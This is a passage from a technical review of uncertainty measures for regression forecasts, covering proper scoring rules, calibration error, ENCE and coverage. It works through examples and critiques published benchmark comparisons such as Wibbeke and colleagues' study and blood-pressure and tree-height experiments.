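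The measures can also rank models differently when the predictive distribution has the wrong shape. Suppose the noise is uniform instead of Gaussian, still with standard deviation 1, so its size never exceeds 1.73. If a model can predict only Gaussians centred on X, log loss is lowest at σ = 1. The 95% interval is then X ± 1.96, which contains every outcome, so QCE is 0.05. Reducing σ to 0.84 brings QCE down to 0 but raises the log loss by 0.034 nats, so no Gaussian does best on both measures. A proper score guarantees that the correct distribution scores best, but here the model cannot predict that distribution.

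### Lower pinball loss, worse calibration

Chung, Char and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Pinball Loss*, prove that a similar conflict exists on every finite data set. Their result concerns the pinball loss, the usual proper score for a single quantile. If a model states q as the quantile at level τ and the outcome is y, the loss is

τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) otherwise.

The temperature model's 90% quantile is 22.6 °C. A reading of 25 °C has a pinball loss of 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16, and a reading of 20 °C has a loss of 0.1 × 2.6 = 0.26. The expected loss is lowest when a share τ of outcomes lies below q, by the same reasoning as for the ends of the interval score. The interval score is 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two ends, and the CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all levels.

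A model has perfect average calibration on a data set if, at every level examined, exactly the stated share of outcomes is at or below the predicted quantiles. According to Proposition 1 in the paper, for any such model there is another with worse average calibration but a lower pinball loss at each of those levels on the same data.

The proof in the *Appendix for “Beyond Pinball Loss”* changes one prediction at a time. At level τ, it takes a case whose outcome is above its predicted quantile and raises that quantile past the outcome. If the new quantile exceeds the outcome by τ/(2(1 − τ)) times the original gap, the loss for that case halves. The other losses don't change, so the total falls, but one more outcome now lies below its quantile. With 100 cases and τ = 0.9, the share of outcomes below their quantiles goes from 0.90 to 0.91.

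Because this construction treats each level separately, it might put a case's 90% quantile above its 95% quantile. A variant avoids this by choosing one case whose outcome is above some of its predicted quantiles and moving all its quantiles onto the outcome. The loss for that case falls to zero at every level, and the shares become too high by one case at the levels whose quantiles were below the outcome.

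In both versions, the improved model uses the outcomes it is tested on, so the proposition is not evidence against the pinball loss as a proper score. On new data, the correct quantiles have both the lowest expected loss and perfect calibration. The proposition does show that lowering the loss on the data in hand can worsen calibration on the same data, and training a flexible model gives this many chances to happen.

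Chung and colleagues also show the conflict on test data in a synthetic example. As they trained a network on the pinball loss, its test loss kept falling while its test calibration got worse. By the time its validation loss was lowest, its forecasts were narrower than the true noise. They add that forecasts sharper than the true noise can never be calibrated, but this is too strong if the noise varies between cases. The earlier forecaster who stated 0.79 and 0.40 degrees on two kinds of day is a counterexample.

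The argument carries over to log loss and QCE. If 95 of 100 outcomes fall inside their 95% intervals, QCE is 0. Replacing the forecast for one of the five misses with a narrow Gaussian centred on the outcome lowers NLPD, but it also puts 96 outcomes inside their intervals and raises QCE to 0.01. Changing one forecast can reduce pinball loss by only a limited amount, because that loss can't fall below zero, but it can reduce NLPD without limit, as the narrow spikes showed.

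### Three parts of a proper score

Any expected proper score splits into three parts, and QCE reflects only one of them. Murphy published this decomposition in 1973 for the Brier score on binary events. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended it to every strictly proper score for targets with finitely many values. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, extended it to continuous targets.

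Take all the occasions on which a forecaster states one particular distribution, and look at how the outcomes on those occasions are actually distributed. That actual distribution is the recalibrated forecast. It is the best anyone could state if they knew nothing except what the forecaster had said. Let L(stated) be the expected loss of the original forecasts, L(recalibrated) that of the recalibrated ones, and L(overall) that of always stating the overall distribution of outcomes. Then

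L(stated) = L(overall) − [L(overall) − L(recalibrated)] + [L(stated) − L(recalibrated)].

As algebra this is trivial, since the added terms cancel. What makes it useful is that neither bracket can be negative. Within each set of occasions the recalibrated forecast is the correct distribution, so under a proper score nothing else has a lower expected loss. The three parts are:

- L(overall), the uncertainty of the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster.
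- The first bracket, called resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate occasions with different outcome distributions. It lowers the loss.
- The second bracket, miscalibration, which measures how far the stated distributions are from the recalibrated ones. It raises the loss.

For log loss, resolution is the mutual information between forecast and outcome, and miscalibration is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the recalibrated forecast to the stated one.

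Pohle works out these terms for the same artificial world and adds three forecasters. The sign-reversed forecaster states a mean of −X. The noisy forecaster sees X plus a measurement error and treats the sum as X. The last forecaster has the same noisy information but correctly allows for the error. The table gives the long-run values when the measurement error has a variance of ½. The uncertainty term is 1.766 throughout.

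| Forecaster | Resolution | Miscalibration | NLPD | QCE at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.347 | 0 | 1.419 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.347 | 0.012 | 1.431 | 0.028 |
| Noisy, recalibrated | 0.203 | 0 | 1.563 | 0 |
| Noisy | 0.203 | 0.106 | 1.669 | 0.060 |
| Underconfident | 0.347 | 0.318 | 1.737 | 0.050 |
| Climatological | 0 | 0 | 1.766 | 0 |
| Sign-reversed | 0.347 | 2.000 | 3.419 | 0.331 |

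The sign-reversed forecaster has by far the worst loss but full resolution, because flipping the sign would undo its mistake. The climatological forecaster has no mistake of this kind to undo. MSLL here equals miscalibration minus resolution, because the trivial model predicts the true overall distribution of outcomes.

QCE measures miscalibration only partially and doesn't measure resolution. If miscalibration is zero, the intervals for each distinct forecast have the right coverage at every level, so the long-run QCE is 0. But a miscalibrated model can also have a QCE of 0, as does the model described earlier with a biased mean and 95% coverage.

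For log loss, coverage does set a lower limit on miscalibration. If a share c of outcomes falls inside intervals with nominal level p, miscalibration is at least

c × ln(c/p) + (1 − c) × ln((1 − c)/(1 − p)).

This is the divergence that remains when one records only whether each outcome fell inside its interval, and discarding detail can't increase a divergence. At the 95% level, coverage of 90% implies a miscalibration of at least 0.021 nats, and coverage of 100% implies at least 0.051. The forecasters with these coverages, k = 0.84 and k = 10, have actual miscalibrations of 0.035 and 1.81. A large QCE therefore means that the log loss is higher than it needs to be, but a small QCE puts no upper limit on the excess.

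The split can explain a change in accuracy that a calibration check would miss. Pohle applied it to average forecasts of US inflation and economic growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, using squared error as the score. The forecasts for the current quarter were much more accurate than those for the next one. Neither set showed signs of miscalibration, so the difference in accuracy came entirely from resolution.

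Those were point forecasts. The terms are much harder to estimate for full predictive distributions, because a regression model rarely predicts the same distribution twice, so most sets of identical forecasts contain a single outcome. Pooling similar forecasts helps when each is a single number, but it doesn't work well for distributions, which can differ in too many ways.

*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) calls the miscalibration term a "proper calibration error" and reports that no general estimator for it exists even in classification, including for the Kullback–Leibler version used with log loss. An analyst can still get a lower bound by fitting a simple correction, such as a shift and a scale factor, on held-out cases and measuring how much it reduces NLPD on others.

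The split also shows when proper scores can disagree with each other. Bröcker calls one forecaster "sufficient" for another if the first could imitate the second by adding randomness to its own forecasts. A sufficient forecaster has at least as much resolution under every proper score, but if it is miscalibrated, its total score could be better or worse than the other's. The underconfident forecaster is sufficient for the climatological one, since anyone who knows X can ignore X and issue the climatological forecast. It does better on log loss (1.737 against 1.766) and CRPS (0.66 against 0.80), but worse on the 95% interval score (7.8 against 6.6), because that score heavily penalises its wide intervals.

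### Maximising sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues' working rule is to state the sharpest distributions that remain calibrated, so calibration comes first. They also conjectured that following this rule is equivalent to finding the ideal forecast, but deliberately kept the conjecture loose because it was unclear how strict the calibration had to be.

Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, proved that among auto-calibrated forecasters, a sharper one has a better expected log loss. A forecaster is auto-calibrated if, whenever it states a given distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Its miscalibration is then zero, so its expected log loss equals the average entropy of its stated distributions, which depends only on the forecasts. In the artificial world, the ideal, recalibrated noisy and climatological forecasters state standard deviations of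 1, 1.15 and 1.41, and their log losses increase in the same order.

The proof measures sharpness by the score's own entropy, whereas Gneiting and colleagues used variance in their conjecture. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) expresses reservations about variance. In the cold front example described earlier, the two-peaked forecast and the single Gaussian fitted to it both have a variance of 10, but their expected log losses would be 2.11 and 2.57 if each were correct. These expected losses are the entropies for log loss, so the two-peaked forecast is sharper by the proof's measure even though the variances are equal.

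In *Evaluating density forecasts*, Mitchell and Wallis concluded that evaluation does not need a separate sharpness criterion. They considered the simulated weather unrealistic for forecasting over time, where each outcome usually depends on earlier ones. In their own, more realistic example, existing statistical methods, including ones based on information measures, could distinguish the competing forecasts.

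Tsyplakov agreed that the criterion seems somewhat excessive, because a proper score already combines sharpness and calibration, and perfect auto-calibration may be out of reach. But he objected to their idea of "complete calibration", which requires PIT values to be uniform and independent over time. In his counterexample, a rule scrambles each value of a series to produce the next. The rule converts the value to a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a large whole number, keeps the fractional part, converts that back to a Gaussian value and adds a little noise. The usual tests would not detect this dependence, so a forecaster who always predicts a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 would pass them. If the noise accounts for 1% of the variance, a forecaster who knows the rule has a log loss 2.3 nats lower.

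Pohle's more practical objection is that the rule does not say how to compare miscalibrated forecasts, and most real forecasts are miscalibrated to some degree. Applied strictly to the first four forecasters, the rule would put the climatological one second, ahead of a forecaster whose only fault is a 10% error in the standard deviation. It also can't help a forecaster decide whether to use imperfect information. The noisy forecaster, who doesn't correct for the measurement error, has a lower log loss than the climatological one only if the error's variance is below ln 2, or about 0.69. Above that, ignoring the measurement is better. Pohle proposes reducing miscalibration and increasing resolution jointly, which amounts to minimising the expected score.

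The rule is easier to defend when it is used only to choose the better of two calibrated forecasts, which is the role *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) gives it. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still gives sharpness subject to calibration as the aim, but uses proper scores to assess both properties at once.

### Better calibrated or better forecast?

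If two models have the same resolution, the one with less miscalibration is also the better forecast under that score. This applies to models that share their means and differ only by a constant scale factor. Even then, QCE can rank the worse model first, as it does with k = 10 and k = 0.8.

When the models carry different information, which one is better depends on the use. Someone who only has to guess whether Y will be above or below zero will be right 75% of the time with the ideal, overconfident or underconfident forecaster, and 50% of the time with the climatological one. Errors in the stated spread don't affect this guess. A regulator who requires that outcomes exceed a stated upper limit 2.5% of the time would prefer the climatological forecaster to the overconfident one. The climatological forecaster meets that requirement exactly, while outcomes exceed the overconfident forecaster's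 limit 3.9% of the time.

The regulator's verdict depends on pooling all cases. Outcomes exceed the climatological forecaster's upper limit 22% of the time when X is 2, but only 0.3% of the time when X is 0. Tsyplakov therefore defines calibration relative to the available information. A forecast is calibrated with respect to X if it matches the distribution of outcomes at each value of X. By that definition the climatological forecaster is badly miscalibrated, and the 0.347 nats of resolution it lacks count as miscalibration. Every forecaster's excess over the ideal log loss is then miscalibration, so "better calibrated" and "better forecast" mean the same thing. But QCE doesn't measure calibration in this sense.

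The choice also depends on whether anyone will correct the forecasts before using them. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves, for classification, that recalibrating a model's output changes only the miscalibration part of its expected loss. The same reasoning applies to the noisy and underconfident forecasters. Without recalibration, the noisy one is better, with an NLPD of 1.669 against 1.737. After ideal recalibration, the underconfident one is better, with 1.419 against 1.563, because halving its standard deviations makes it identical to the ideal forecaster, while no correction can remove the noise from the other's measurements. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes using coverage tests to diagnose particular faults and proper scores to judge the whole distribution. Here, an analyst who saw coverage of 99.99% would know to narrow the underconfident forecaster's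 intervals, and could then use the NLPD after that correction to decide which model to keep.

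## What have experiments found when such measures are compared?

Researchers usually choose a test of uncertainty to suit what a method outputs. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021) write in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* that people compare methods that output a density by their log-likelihood on a test set, and often test methods that output intervals by counting how many outcomes fall inside them. Log loss and coverage therefore often appear in different papers, about different models.

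*Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (Xiong, Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison from robotics, tested four measures on synthetic data with four types of uncertainty and test sets of different sizes. Two were negative log-likelihood (NLPD) and the calibration error of Kuleshov and colleagues. The other two depend only on the order of the stated uncertainties, so doubling every standard deviation would not change them. They are the rank correlation between stated uncertainty and error, and the area under the sparsification error, which measures how fast the remaining error falls as the most uncertain cases are removed. The study favoured the calibration error as the most stable and interpretable of the four.

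In a larger study, *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) compared 13 measures on 26 data sets and reached a different recommendation, the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE). They also warned that researchers could make a method look successful by choosing a favourable measure. The warning is sound, but several of the experiments behind the recommendation provide weaker evidence than they appear to.

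### Expected normalised calibration error

ENCE compares the size of the stated standard deviations with the size of the actual errors, separately for confident and less confident forecasts:

1. Sort the test cases by stated standard deviation and divide them into B bins.
2. In each bin j, compute the root mean stated variance, RMVⱼ, and the root mean squared error, RMSEⱼ.
3. Average the relative gaps: ENCE = (1/B) × Σ |RMVⱼ − RMSEⱼ| / RMVⱼ.

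Suppose a temperature model predicts a standard deviation of 1 °C on settled days and 3 °C on unsettled days, while its root mean squared errors are 1.2 °C and 2.4 °C. In each bin, the gap is 0.2 times the predicted standard deviation, so ENCE is 0.2. If the errors are Gaussian and the two kinds of day are equally common, the 95% intervals contain about 90% of readings on settled days and 99% on unsettled days. Pooled coverage is 94.2%, so QCE is only 0.008.

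ENCE also has weaknesses. If the means are correct and every standard deviation is k times the correct one, ENCE equals |1 − 1/k| in the long run. Halving the standard deviations gives 1 and doubling them gives 0.5, and the value never exceeds 1 however wide the forecasts become. ENCE also doesn't measure the shape of the distribution, and it can't distinguish a bias from scatter of the same size.

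ENCE, like QCE, does not reward more informative forecasts. In the simulated weather, the climatological forecaster states a standard deviation of √2 every day and has a root mean squared error of √2, so its ENCE is 0, the same as the ideal forecaster's. This contradicts Wibbeke and colleagues, who write that ENCE captures sharpness as well as accuracy.

### Two clusters of measures

For each data set, Wibbeke and colleagues trained a deep ensemble of five small neural networks, each on its own resampled copy of the training data. They trained each network to output a Gaussian by minimising log loss. They used 70% of the cases for training and the other 30% for testing. The 16 real data sets have between 164 and 34,941 cases each, on subjects such as concrete, wine and power stations. The 10 synthetic data sets have 1,000 noise-free cases each.

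The 13 measures include NLPD but not MSLL. The one labelled "PICP" is the absolute gap between coverage and 95%, which is QCE as the term is used here.

Wibbeke and colleagues ranked the 16 real data sets from best to worst by each measure, then computed the rank correlation between every pair of measures. Two clusters emerged:

- Root mean squared error, sharpness, NLPD, CRPS, the interval score and the pinball loss ranked the data sets similarly.
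- Kuleshov's calibration score, the average coverage gap over several levels and the binned QCE formed a second cluster, to which ENCE belonged more loosely.

Pooled coverage, the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) and the uncertainty calibration error (UCE) belonged to neither cluster. UCE is a relative of ENCE that compares squared errors with variances and does not divide by the variance. Some correlations between the clusters were moderately negative, so the two clusters gave partly opposite rankings. On the synthetic data, the clusters remained but the negative correlations disappeared, except that ENCE now had weak to moderate negative correlations with most other measures.

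The six measures in the first cluster all depend on the target's unit. The preprint attributes the cluster to its members being proper scoring rules, but that can't be the whole reason, because root mean squared error scores only the means and sharpness doesn't depend on the outcomes at all. According to the preprint's appendix, Wibbeke and colleagues rescaled the inputs to lie between 0 and 1, but they describe no such step for the targets. A data set with targets in the hundreds will therefore tend to rank badly on all six measures, and one with targets below 1 will tend to rank well. Converting one target from metres to millimetres could move its data set from the top of the first cluster's ranking to the bottom without changing coverage or ENCE.

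The synthetic data have this problem too. They exclude noise, which is the preprint's stated reason for using them, but their targets also differ in scale. The arctangent never exceeds 1.57 in absolute value, while the Friedman2 function can exceed 1,000.

Even with a common unit, ranking results across data sets would mix the quality of the model with the difficulty of the task. For example, suppose one target has a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and its model predicts half that, while another has a noise standard deviation of 10 and its model is exactly right. The NLPDs are −0.08 and 3.72, so log loss ranks the first data set higher even though its model is overconfident, while coverage ranks the second higher. This disagreement doesn't show a fault in either measure, because nobody has to choose between forecasts for different targets. MSLL would have removed the units but not the difference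 in difficulty.

The comparisons also use few data sets. With 16 data sets, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.5 in magnitude to be significant at the usual 5% level, and with 10 it must be at least about 0.65. The weak to moderate negative correlations of ENCE on the synthetic data could be due to chance.

This part of the study tested only one model on each data set, so it could not show whether log loss and coverage rank models differently.

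### What a change of 3% means

In the next experiment, Wibbeke and colleagues held the data fixed and applied four recalibration methods to the ensembles on the 16 real data sets. Isotonic regression adjusts the predicted cumulative probabilities, variance scaling rescales the variances, and the other two, GP-Normal and GP-Beta, fit more flexible corrections. They recorded the percentage change in each measure and treated anything under 3% as no change.

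Measures within a cluster usually moved in the same direction, but the clusters often differed. Measures in the first cluster often changed little or not at all, while those in the second changed more, some improving and others worsening. For nearly every combination of data set and method, at least one measure improved while another worsened.

Some contradiction among the 13 measures was almost certain because they include both coverage and sharpness. Widening intervals that were too narrow improves coverage but by definition worsens sharpness, so a successful recalibration will usually improve one measure and worsen the other.

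The 3% threshold creates a second problem, because it treats the measures unequally. A perfectly calibrated model has a long-run QCE and ENCE of zero, so even a small fault is a huge percentage increase. A proper score starts from the loss due to unavoidable noise, and the same fault is a small fraction of that. The unevenness shows most clearly in the study's last experiment, which damaged forecasts deliberately. The first of its four distortions multiplied every stated standard deviation by 0.9. For the temperature forecast with a correct standard deviation of 2 °C, the long-run values are:

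| Measure | Stated σ = 2 °C | Stated σ = 1.8 °C | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
| Sharpness (average stated σ) | 2.00 | 1.80 | −10%, counted as better |
| CRPS | 1.128 | 1.131 | +0.3% |
| NLPD | 2.112 | 2.124 | +0.6% |
| 95% interval score | 9.35 | 9.56 | +2.2% |
| QCE at 95% | 0 | 0.028 | no finite percentage |
| ENCE | 0 | 0.111 | no finite percentage |

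No measure from the first cluster gets worse by as much as 3%. Wibbeke and colleagues also found that the second cluster detected this distortion almost every time, while the first generally missed it. That result is nearly inevitable, because CRPS rises by 3% only when the standard deviations are about a third too small or nearly 40% too large.

A percentage change in NLPD has no fixed meaning, because the distortion adds 0.012 nats whatever the unit, but the starting value depends on the unit. If the same temperatures are in tens of degrees, NLPD goes from −0.190 to −0.179, a change of 6.3% in size, which exceeds the threshold. Dividing by the negative starting value would make this deterioration look like an improvement. The preprint does not mention dividing by the absolute value instead.

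Wibbeke and colleagues conclude that log loss is largely insensitive to changes in the stated uncertainty alone, and they see this as a reason not to use it as the only measure of calibration. Their conclusion holds only for small errors, since halving the standard deviation raises the loss by 0.81 nats. Even a standard deviation that is 10% too small may matter to someone who relies on the 95% interval, because 7.8% of outcomes then fall outside it instead of 5%.

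The second distortion multiplied the standard deviations by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 across the cases. The second cluster gave mixed results, sometimes showing an improvement. Intervals that are too wide in some cases nearly offset those that are too narrow in others, so pooled coverage falls only from 95% to about 94.85% in the long run. Random variation on a test set of ordinary size is easily larger than that. Expected log loss also rises by only about 0.003 nats.

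### Predictions drawn around the truth

The third distortion multiplied every predicted mean by 0.9 and left the standard deviations unchanged. This reliably worsened NLPD but often improved the other proper scores. Wibbeke and colleagues concluded that those scores had failed to detect the damaged forecasts, but whether that is right depends on how they made the original forecasts.

For each real target value y, they drew a prediction ŷ from a Gaussian with mean y and standard deviation σ, and used the same σ as the forecast's standard deviation. They describe these forecasts as perfectly calibrated. This is true over all cases together, since the z-scores follow a standard Gaussian and every central interval has the right coverage. However, a user of the forecast knows ŷ but not y, and the outcomes that go with a given ŷ need not be centred on it.

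Suppose the targets are Gaussian with mean m and variance τ², and σ is the same for all cases. Given the prediction ŷ, the outcome is then Gaussian with

mean m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (ŷ − m) and variance σ²τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The factor τ²/(τ² + σ²) is below 1, so the correct forecast lies closer to the overall mean than ŷ does. An unusually high prediction is more likely to come from a fairly high target with an upward error than from an extremely high target with no error.

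With m = 0 and τ = σ = 1, the factor is ½. The long-run values for three forecasts based on the same ŷ are:

| Forecast | NLPD | CRPS | Outcomes inside 95% interval | ENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ŷ, σ = 1 ("perfectly calibrated") | 1.419 | 0.564 | 95.0% | 0 |
| Mean 0.9ŷ, σ = 1 ("distorted") | 1.329 | 0.512 | 97.0% | 0.094 |
| Mean 0.5ŷ, σ = 0.71 (correct given ŷ) | 1.072 | 0.399 | 95.0% | 0 |

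Multiplying by 0.9 moves every mean towards its correct value, so CRPS falls by 9% and NLPD by 0.09 nats. QCE rises from 0 to 0.020 and ENCE from 0 to 0.094, because the stated standard deviation is now slightly too large for the smaller errors. The "distorted" forecast is better than the original, but under the benchmark ENCE would count as right and CRPS as wrong.

This explains only some of the score improvements that Wibbeke and colleagues reported as mistakes. Their distortion multiplies predictions by 0.9, which shrinks them towards zero, not towards the mean of the targets. The mean squared error changes from σ² to 0.01 × (m² + τ²) + 0.81σ², which is lower only if σ is more than about 23% of the targets' root mean square. For a power station with an average output of 450 MW and a forecast standard deviation of 5 MW, the distortion introduces an error of 45 MW, and any reasonable score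 should get worse.

In the benchmark, σ depends on the range of the targets. If the range is large, the root mean square of σ is about 7% of it, and shrinking reduces the squared error when the targets' root mean square is below about 30% of the range. Strongly skewed targets, such as the area burnt by forest fires, plausibly meet this condition because most values are close to zero. Targets spread evenly from zero to a maximum do not, because their root mean square is 58% of the range.

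The case for shrinking is stronger for targets with small numerical values. The preprint's formula for σ adds a squared sine, which varies between 0 and 1 in the target's unit, whatever the target's range. A target with a range of 0.2 would get an average σ of about 0.5, more than twice its range. If its values lie near zero, the predictions are mostly noise, and shrinking them should improve a proper score.

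In *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression*, Schrödter, Pauls and Gieseke (2026) trained a network to predict quantiles of tree height from satellite images. When they grouped the test cases by measured height, the model looked badly miscalibrated for tall trees. Above 30 m, fewer than 70% of the measured heights were at or below even the predicted 95% quantile. When they grouped the cases by predicted height, every group was well calibrated. The second grouping is the relevant one for users, who have the prediction but not the measurement. Wibbeke and colleagues, by contrast, built the forecasts that their benchmark labels perfect to be centred correctly when cases are grouped by measured value.

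### Standard deviations near zero

NLPD probably differed from the other proper scores under the third distortion because of a feature of the formula for σ other than shrinkage. Shrinkage does not explain the difference, since NLPD improves along with CRPS in the worked example. The formula printed in the preprint adds 5% of the targets' range, the squared sine, and a random Gaussian term whose standard deviation is also 5% of the range. If the sum is negative, a small positive constant replaces it.

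When the range is in the hundreds, the sine hardly matters and the sum is negative in roughly one case in six. In those cases the prediction is almost exact and its stated standard deviation is near zero. The preprint gives no value for the constant, but suppose it is 0.001 and the prediction is 50. Multiplying the prediction by 0.9 then produces a z-score of 5,000 and a log loss of about 12.5 million nats, while CRPS rises by only 5. A few such cases are enough to make NLPD worse, whatever happens in the others.

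The fourth distortion combined both kinds of error, multiplying the means by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and the standard deviations by factors from 1.1 to 0.9. Measures in the second cluster showed an improvement on about half the data sets. NLPD, CWC, ENCE and UCE mostly got worse, as Wibbeke and colleagues thought they should. Because some data sets are small, they repeated the whole experiment 100 times and counted how often each measure got worse by at least 3% under the fourth distortion. CWC was the most stable, and ENCE was slightly ahead of UCE. Detection was weakest on the two smallest data sets, with 206 and 164 cases.

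The cases with near-zero standard deviations probably raised the detection rates here too. Almost any error in the mean puts these cases outside their intervals, so coverage on a target with a wide range falls from 95% to about 80% or less. CWC then multiplies the average interval width by more than 1,800. If the bins for ENCE hold equal numbers of cases, at least one bin contains only near-zero standard deviations, and its relative gap is very large. Real models rarely produce near-zero standard deviations in a sixth of their forecasts, so these detection rates may not carry over to them.

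The repetitions show how often a measure rises after damage, but not how often it rises after an improvement. A user needs to know both, because a measure that always rose would have a perfect record. The experiment also includes no distortion that only overstates the uncertainty, so it does not test a weakness of both coverage and ENCE, their limited response to forecasts that are far too wide.

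Wibbeke and colleagues preferred ENCE to CWC because CWC covers only a single level and needs a penalty parameter. They say ENCE has no such parameter, although the user has to choose the number of bins. They used 10 bins and found no substantial change with 7 or 15. In the abstract of the published version (Wibbeke, Schönfisch and colleagues, 2026, *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning*), they are more cautious than in the preprint, calling ENCE and CWC the most dependable measures "within our Gaussian uncertainty-based test framework".

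ENCE is useful as a diagnostic because it can find groups of forecasts whose standard deviations don't match their errors, a mismatch that pooled coverage can miss. The benchmark gives no good reason to choose a model by ENCE, since a model that ignores its inputs can score perfectly. None of these objections applies to the preprint's other advice, which is to report several measures with a theoretical basis.

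### Blood pressure from pulse signals

Comparing several models on one test set avoids the problems of units and difficulty. Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, predicted blood pressure from ten-second recordings of the pulse, made by shining light through the skin. They applied several uncertainty methods to two types of network. In one version of the task, the test recordings came from the same 1,293 patients as the training recordings. The blood-pressure tables give CRPS instead of log loss; both are proper scoring rules.

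The table shows results for five of the methods on systolic pressure, using the larger network. Bench and colleagues report the coverage of the interval within one standard deviation of the mean as a ratio to its nominal level, about 68.3%. The coverage and QCE columns are calculated from those ratios.

| Method | CRPS (mmHg) | Coverage at 68.3% | QCE at 68.3% | ENCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | **5.99** | 74.1% | 0.058 | 0.062 |
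| Deep ensemble | 6.18 | 75.6% | 0.073 | 0.103 |
| Single network, conformal correction | 6.62 | 68.3% | **0.001** | 0.073 |
| Single network | 6.63 | 65.5% | 0.027 | 0.133 |
| Quantile regression, temperature scaling | 6.71 | 71.1% | 0.028 | **0.027** |

Of the five methods compared, a different one does best on each measure. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and averages over many runs, has the best CRPS. The conformal correction gives the best coverage. Quantile regression with temperature scaling, which rescales the predicted spread, has the best ENCE but the worst CRPS.

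Much of the difference in CRPS comes from the point predictions. The mean absolute error is 8.38 mmHg with dropout, 9.28 with the single network and 9.38 with quantile regression. Dropout's intervals are too wide, but its predictions contain more information about the patient. The conformal correction leaves the single network's point predictions unchanged. It reduces QCE from 0.027 to 0.001 but CRPS only from 6.63 to 6.62, which is consistent with a modest error in σ having little effect on CRPS.

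For the smaller network, the methods' CRPS values for systolic pressure range from 7.27 to 7.53, a difference of under 4%, while the highest ENCE value is about seven times the lowest (0.116 against 0.016). In percentage terms, the choice of method would seem to matter little under CRPS and a great deal under ENCE.

The measures sometimes agree on the best method. In a harder version of the task, where all the test patients were new, the deep ensemble with the larger network had the best CRPS for systolic pressure (8.71), the best coverage at this level (equal to the nominal level to three decimal places) and the best ENCE (0.041).

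In that version, the conformal correction made calibration worse. The single network's 68.3% intervals contained about 65% of outcomes before the correction and 59% after it, while ENCE rose from 0.109 to 0.231. CRPS rose only slightly, from 8.81 to 8.88. The correction used recordings from 45 patients and the test used 144 others, so the two groups may not have been similar enough for the method's guarantee to apply. Bench and colleagues also say the implementation may have been faulty, and they draw no firm conclusions about which method is best for new patients.

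### Proteins and trees

Log loss and coverage can also rank models the same way while point accuracy ranks them differently. Van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes*, compared a deep Gaussian process, a deep sigma point process and a deep ensemble on 45,730 protein structures. A deep Gaussian process stacks several Gaussian processes in layers. A deep sigma point process is a variant that replaces the random sampling between layers with a small set of learned points. The target is a distance between 0 and 21 ångströms. The coverage column below averages the absolute gap over equally spaced levels.

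| Model | NLPD | Average coverage gap | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep sigma point process | 2.985 | 0.026 | 4.016 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.387 | 0.112 | 5.525 |
| Deep Gaussian process | 3.412 | 0.132 | 3.425 |

Log loss and coverage rank the three models in the same order. According to the paper's text, both Gaussian process models beat the ensemble on log loss, but the paper's table puts the ensemble slightly ahead of the deep Gaussian process. The deep Gaussian process has the most accurate point predictions but the worst log loss and coverage, because it is overconfident at nearly every level. If its errors were Gaussian, a constant standard deviation of about 4.3 ångströms would have given it an NLPD of 2.88, better than that of any of the three models.

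The forecasts are also poor, which the agreement between the measures does not show. A uniform forecast over the range 0 to 21 has a loss of ln 21, or 3.04 nats, on every protein. The ensemble and the deep Gaussian process both do worse, and the deep sigma point process does only 0.06 nats better. Comparing the models with a baseline, as MSLL does, would have made this obvious.

Log loss and calibration error ranked the models differently on a second task, recognising epileptic seizures. The ensemble had a better log loss than the deep sigma point process (0.073 against 0.091) but a worse calibration error (0.040 against 0.035). Because this task has yes/no outcomes, the calibration error applies to predicted probabilities rather than intervals.

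Comparisons of coverage can give different results at different levels. In the tree-height study, Schrödter and colleagues compared quantile regression with two networks trained to minimise log loss, one predicting a Gaussian distribution for height and the other a Gaussian for the logarithm of height. The test set had about 49,000 laser measurements from space. During training, all three versions in the table allowed for small errors in the positions of the laser measurements.

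| Model | Coverage at 50% | Coverage at 90% | Average width of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 66% | 93% | 9.2 m |
| Log-Gaussian | 58% | 92% | 8.7 m |
| Quantile regression | 47% | 87% | 6.3 m |

At the 90% level, QCE is 0.03 for the Gaussian model, 0.02 for the log-Gaussian model and 0.03 for quantile regression, so the log-Gaussian model is slightly better than the other two. At the 50% level, the values are 0.16, 0.08 and 0.03, and quantile regression is clearly the best. The Gaussian model's 50% intervals contain more than half of the observations, which is typical when a Gaussian is fitted to errors that are mostly small but occasionally very large.

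Schrödter and colleagues report no log loss or interval score for these models, so readers have to judge the trade-off between coverage and width themselves. Quantile regression's 90% intervals contain fewer than 90% of the measured heights, but they are about 30% narrower than the Gaussian model's. An older global map of tree heights, which they also tested, does worse than quantile regression on both coverage and width. Its 90% intervals contain only 64% of the measured heights and average 12.8 m, twice the width of those from quantile regression.

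## What happens when a model is trained or adjusted to do well on one measure?

Most neural networks that predict a Gaussian distribution learn by minimising log loss on their training data, and analysts often adjust the network afterwards to improve its coverage. Training on MSLL would give the same network as training on NLPD, because the two differ only by a constant. Training on QCE would not work, because a small change in the parameters usually moves no outcome across the end of an interval. The number of outcomes inside the interval then stays the same, so QCE doesn't indicate which way to change the parameters.

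### Large errors, small corrections

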